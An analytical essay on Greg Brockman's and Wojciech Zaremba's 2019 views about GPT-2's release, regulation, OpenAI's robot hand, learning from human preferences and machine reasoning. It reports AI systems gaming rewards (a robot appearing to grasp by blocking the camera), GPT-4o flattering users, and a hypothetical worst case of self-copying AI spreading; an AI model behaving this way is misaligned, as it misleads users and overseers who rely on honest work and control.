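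He therefore argued for iterative deployment, releasing slightly better systems to the public one after another so that problems appear while they are small. People try each version, criticise it, and show the developer its fundamental faults. He contrasted this with a developer that keeps improving a system in private until there is a "huge overhang", a large gap between what it has built and what the world has experienced. Releasing that system could then have random and chaotic effects on the world.

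Although Brockman had used the same uncertainty as a reason to hold GPT-2 back, the two views conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI was now offering its models through an API. Users reach the models on OpenAI's own servers, so the company can monitor their access and withdraw it. If a user finds that GPT-3 can do something dangerous, OpenAI can change the model, block the request or close the account, whereas it can't stop people who have downloaded GPT-2's weights from using them. An API therefore lets outsiders test a model without making its release permanent, which addresses much of the concern that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2.

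Offering the model through an API doesn't resolve every concern about release. OpenAI can't recall spam that a customer has already sent. The critics of 2019 also don't get everything they wanted, since outsiders can query the model but can't examine its weights or run it without permission. And OpenAI can sell access to an API. A company that earns money from every release has a reason to believe that releasing is the safe choice, even when its argument for release is sincere.

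Zaremba assumes that the first problems will be small, which is the biggest weakness in his argument. The assumption is reasonable for a model that gives wrong answers or writes bad code, but less so for one that could help somebody attack a power grid. In that case, the first serious misuse might be a disaster, and the person who discovers the ability may not want to report it. Zaremba himself would not have put an AI therapist straight into high-stakes cases, but he didn't say how OpenAI should recognise a model that was too dangerous for the next small step.

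### The dispute over what GPT-2 had shown

OpenAI revisited the GPT-2 decision in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly become able to solve world-changing problems. To prepare for that moment, it said, it had treated GPT-2 with far more caution than the model's apparent power called for. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

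Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected on X. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and did not assume that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. He thought that releasing the model immediately would probably have been fine in hindsight, but that this did not make it responsible given what people knew at the time. He worried that OpenAI's new account of the release would make concerns look alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

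Brockman's interview mostly supports Brundage. Brockman described gradual progress from a toy to GPT-2 to some much more capable successor, with a line to draw somewhere along the way, and he didn't mention AGI arriving suddenly. OpenAI is right that it was more cautious than GPT-2's abilities required, since Brockman called the decision a test case and said it could have gone either way. Brundage's version also makes events look slightly more orderly than they were, because OpenAI announced the staged release only in May, after three months of criticism. OpenAI seems to have worked out much of iterative deployment as it went along.

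In 2026 the United States government was directly involved in decisions about releasing AI models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In 2019 OpenAI had made its own decision to hold back GPT-2, mainly because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam. Anthropic could withdraw its models because it had kept their weights private, but no government could have withdrawn GPT-2 after OpenAI published its full weights in November 2019.

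### Measurement before regulation

Brockman wanted governments involved in AI, but he told Fridman in 2019 that it was "not the time for regulation" but "the time for measurement". He thought public bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, should assess how advanced the technology was and how fast it was progressing. Existing regulators could handle narrow uses, as the highway safety agency does with self-driving cars, and rules for AGI would come later. He feared that early rules would stifle a young field, though he also thought it would be wrong to "blaze ahead" without involving anyone else.

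This was reasonable advice in 2019, when few officials knew what a language model was. But Brockman didn't say what a government would have to measure to know when to start regulating.

An executive order of June 2026 comes fairly close to what Brockman recommended. It calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But Lawfare's analysis calls it a licensing system in practice, because the government has also shown that it can restrict a release. Officials who can test a model before its release will sometimes want to block it, so measurement and regulation are harder to separate than he suggested.

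In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump. He also helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future says that differing state rules would hold back American AI, which is close to Brockman's earlier worry about stifling the field. But incident reports also help a government learn what AI systems are doing, and in 2019 he wanted that to come first.

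## How did they expect machines to learn physical skill, human values and reasoning?

Brockman and Zaremba expected machines to learn physical skill, human values and reasoning, because they thought nobody could write down the rules. A programmer can't list every way a cube might slip between a robot's fingers, or define good behaviour in code, but a machine might learn from practice, examples or people's judgements. By December 2026 this approach had worked best for reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It had worked less well for values, and OpenAI had given up on its robot hand in 2020.

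### The robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

Zaremba's robotics team deliberately chose a task that it thought nobody could solve with hand-written instructions. Engineers usually build a robot for one job, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, so a robot that opens bottles probably has a bottle opener where its hand would be. Human hands can handle many kinds of objects, so the team tried to make a five-fingered robot hand turn a Rubik's Cube.

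The team trained the hand's neural network by reinforcement learning. The network received a reward for each turn it completed and a penalty four times as large if it dropped the cube. Learning this way takes an enormous amount of practice, so it had to happen in simulation. But no simulation matches a real hand exactly, and a skill that depends on the simulation's inaccuracies will fail on the real hand.

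The team dealt with this through domain randomisation, which means training in many simulations with randomly varied physics. The friction, the size of the cube and even gravity change from one to the next. A network that copes with all of them has a good chance of coping with the real world too. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe an automatic version:

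1. Training starts in a single simulation, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The program regularly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and tests the network there.
3. If the network does well, the program widens the range. If it does badly, the program narrows it.

The team tested this on an easier task, turning a block to a series of target positions. Each attempt ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

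| How the team varied the simulations | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two networks did about equally well in simulation, so simulation results alone would have been very misleading. The comparison slightly disadvantages the human-chosen ranges, because the team had not retuned them after changing the hardware. An earlier network had achieved 18.8 successes on the old equipment after months of tuning. The automatic method still beat that result, though each real-world figure comes from only ten attempts.

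The network also had a memory, which let it adjust to the particular cube it was holding. Zaremba explained that if one side was stiff, the network could detect this and press harder next time. He compared it to picking up a lighter weight after a bench press, when the arms take a second to adapt. Akkaya and colleagues think this ability came from the variety of simulations, because the network could not memorise a separate solution for each.

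Training on the cube took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The finished system could undo a scramble that needed 15 turns of the cube's faces in 60% of attempts, but only 20% for the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. These figures are for a cube with built-in sensors that measured the position of its faces. Using cameras alone, the system never undid the hardest scrambles.

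A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, chose the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle, and the neural network controlled the fingers. People already knew how to write down a solution to the cube, so the network did not need to learn one. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, complained that OpenAI's presentation gave the public the impression that the network had worked out the solution itself. His complaint is fair about the title, which says "solving", but less fair about the paper, where Akkaya and colleagues state plainly that their problem was sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence".

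### Why OpenAI closed the robotics team

In a 2021 episode of another podcast, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*, Zaremba revealed that he had disbanded OpenAI's robotics team. OpenAI told VentureBeat in July 2021 that it had decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research. Zaremba said the decision was hard and that he still believed in the team's approach. He thought OpenAI would have continued the work if it had been a robotics company.

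His main reason was a lack of data. The team had first believed that a robot could get very far by generating its own experience. By 2021 he thought pre-training, in which a model first learns from a huge body of existing material, gave "100X cheaper IQ points". GPT-3 could learn from much of the internet's text, but there was no comparable store of recordings from a robot's point of view. Simulation could supply endless practice with one cube, but not broad knowledge of how objects behave.

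The hardware made things worse. Robots need maintenance, and engineers can't copy them a million times or replay an experiment exactly. Akkaya and colleagues report that they redesigned parts of the hand to make its tendons last longer. Delay also hurt performance. Zaremba told Fridman about a colleague whose model seemed to be better at the cube than everyone else's. The model was the same, but he was running it on a laptop with a faster processor, so the hand reacted sooner. The need for quick reactions was a problem for Zaremba's larger ambitions, since the most capable networks are huge and need time to compute.

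Zaremba told Fridman that if he were starting a robotics company, he would spend around $10 million recording people steering robots by remote control, then train a model to imitate them. In the longer run, he hoped models would learn common sense about the physical world from video, as GPT had learned from text.

OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024, when it began building a new team. Business Insider reported in January 2026 that about a hundred people were steering robot arms through household chores at an OpenAI laboratory to record training data. This is very close to what Zaremba recommended. It also suggests he was right about the shortage of data, because OpenAI is now paying people to produce it.

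### Brockman's comparison with cats and children

Brockman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that alignment was less hopeless than it looked, because machines might learn from examples what humans want. He said people decide the problem is impossible because they can't see how anyone could write down human values. But nobody can write down the rules for telling a cat from a dog in a picture either, and machines learned to do that from examples. OpenAI's early experiments suggested that they could learn human preferences too.

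He also compared alignment to raising a child. A baby can become a great person or an evil one, and much of the difference comes from feedback and good examples. Humans are the only general intelligence we know of and they learn values this way, so he thought similar methods might well work for an AGI.

The comparison with cats shows that a machine can learn a concept without a definition. However, a program that labels photographs doesn't search for ones that will fool it, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learning searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so it can exploit mistakes in what it has been taught to value.

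The comparison with children is weaker. A child is born with a human brain, including whatever makes people capable of sympathy and shame, and an AI system may have nothing similar. Brockman's example also includes a baby who grows up to be evil. A society can survive some bad people because each has limited power, but an AGI's power might not be limited in this way.

### How a machine learns from people's preferences

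The experiments behind Brockman's optimism included a project by OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a score to maximise. Instead, three things happened side by side:

- The system tried out behaviour, and a person watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one in each pair.
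- A neural network called the reward model learned to predict those choices by giving each moment of a clip a number.
- The system used reinforcement learning to earn as much of this predicted reward as possible.

To turn rewards into a prediction, the researchers added up the numbers for each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, then:

chance that a person prefers the first clip = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

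Suppose the two clips' total rewards are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 would also give 73%. If the person picks the second clip, training shifts the rewards to make that choice more likely. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps the prediction from going above 95%, however large the difference.

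In the best-known experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula. The robot learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour, and could land upright and flip again. The researchers judged the result by watching it, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement.

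They tested the system on tasks with a known score, which they hid from it. With 700 human comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robotics tasks. The Atari video games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the system could not get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing to judge.

### When people reward the wrong thing

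The main objection to this method is that it teaches a machine to win approval, and people approve of things that aren't good for them or that they have misunderstood. OpenAI saw a simple case in 2017, when a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The same thing has happened with chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

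The problem went beyond one badly chosen reward. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers more highly, so a company that trains on such ratings will get more flattery even if nobody there wants it.

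One partial answer is to collect human feedback throughout training, which Christiano and colleagues found was necessary. When they collected it only at the start, a system playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, so the rallies never ended. Continued feedback lets people correct this kind of behaviour, provided they can see that it's wrong.

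Zaremba suggested to Fridman that people could review a whole conversation and mark where the AI could have been more loving. This should catch some flattery, because advice that felt pleasant at the time may look bad later. He also told Gradient Dissent that safety would need several layers, as in an aeroplane. Developers might filter the training data, then add human feedback, then check the model's output.

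Zaremba pointed out that a computer can run code and test the result, so the developer depends less on human opinion for programming. This is probably the best answer to the worry that people can't judge everything, but it doesn't work for advice about a marriage or a political question. People still have to judge those answers, and the method goes wrong in how it treats their approval.

### AI friends, and building from love

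Zaremba saw a risk in AI that tries to win its users' attention. When Fridman asked whether he looked forward to having AI friends, Zaremba said yes, if the system truly wished him well and did not try to maximise the time he spent with it. He has human friends he can call after months of silence as if no time had passed, because "they are not holding to you". He wanted an AI to help him with his own goals in the same way.

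Fridman objected that manipulation, possessiveness and insecurity are part of how close friendships form, and that developers might even need to "engineer assholes" so that people appreciate the kind ones. Zaremba replied that people shouldn't assume they need to suffer to appreciate good things. Zaremba's position is more convincing here because an AI company, unlike a human friend, has a financial interest in making its software possessive.

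OpenAI adopted much the same aim in August 2025, when it said it did not judge ChatGPT by how much time people spend on it. But it also said it looks at whether people come back each day, week or month. People return to flattering tools as well as useful ones, so OpenAI can't tell from this measure which kind it has built.

Fridman argued that everyone who builds AI, from the most junior engineer to the chief executive, should think about the worst that could happen. Zaremba agreed, but said that fear is debilitating and that he preferred to build "out of love rather than fear".

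On Gradient Dissent he described a worst case in which several organisations build superhuman AI, and both people and the AI systems keep altering the code. Sooner or later a change produces a system whose main goal is to copy itself, much as a mutation can turn a cell cancerous, and such systems spread because they are good at copying themselves. He called existential risk possible but declined to give a probability. He also thought that small bad outcomes might be useful, because they would show the public that the problems were real.

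His preference for love is reasonable advice about motivation, since frightened people often think badly. It is less useful as a guide to engineering, because somebody still has to look for ways the system could fail, whatever motivates them.

### Whose values?

Even a perfect method for learning preferences would not settle whose preferences a machine should learn, a question Brockman left to OpenAI's policy team. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers decided what each task was, wrote one or two sentences of instructions, and paid contractors to compare the clips.

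The formula also hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to a moral question and 40% prefer answer B. A reward model that fits their choices will assign A a slightly higher reward. A system that maximises reward will then answer A every time, so the 40% never get the answer they prefer. This hardly matters for backflips, but it would matter a great deal to the rival countries Brockman had in mind.

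Neither man offered a procedure for settling such disagreements. Zaremba said on Gradient Dissent that OpenAI could share what it built by giving people money, giving them the technology, or giving humanity as a whole a say in how to use it. Only the last would answer Brockman's question, and Zaremba said it still had to be worked out.

### Brockman's forecast about reasoning

Brockman told Fridman in 2019 that making GPT-2 bigger was unlikely to produce full reasoning. People can think harder about a problem and get a better answer, he said, whereas GPT-2 does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. He suggested that letting the model write out "a whole sequence of thoughts" and keeping only the last part might fix this. He didn't know whether this kind of small change would be enough or whether reasoning would need many new ideas and take decades. He and Sutskever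 were just starting a team to work on reasoning.

Zaremba had a similar idea. He said on Gradient Dissent that if he could start afresh, he would study models that control how much computation they use, perhaps through an inner monologue. He told Fridman that he wanted to build a system whose answers were worth waiting five minutes for.

This describes today's reasoning models well. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024. It writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and the user sees only a summary. A model that writes a thousand words before answering uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as one that writes ten. OpenAI found that o1's results improved as it spent longer thinking.

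Brockman didn't explain how a model would learn to have useful thoughts. OpenAI later trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which works especially well when a computer can check the final answer. Zaremba's remark about running code is closer to this method. Brockman's small change was nearly enough, but making it work took more than five years and models much larger than GPT-2.

### Theorem proving and the Riemann hypothesis

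Fridman asked both men what would convince them that a machine could think. Brockman named theorem proving, and said that programming and finding security flaws in code draw on the same kind of reasoning. Zaremba named proving one particular conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it describes where a certain function equals zero. It matters because those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

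AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so it has now passed Zaremba's test as well as Brockman's. Fridman had predicted that as soon as a machine proved it, people would say the problem must have been easy. He gave the example of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had dismissed the game-playing program AlphaZero as a "homework problem". Zaremba agreed that this keeps happening in AI, and said there is no ultimate benchmark because people get used to each success.

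It would be hard to say that about a problem that mathematicians failed to solve for more than 160 years. Some experts have instead raised their expectations in response to AI's recent results. In 2019 Fridman joked about OpenAI's reasoning team settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The question is still open, but Scott Aaronson, who studies such problems, wrote on his blog in November 2026 that he now felt a proof that P and NP differ was not far off. His colleague Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine.
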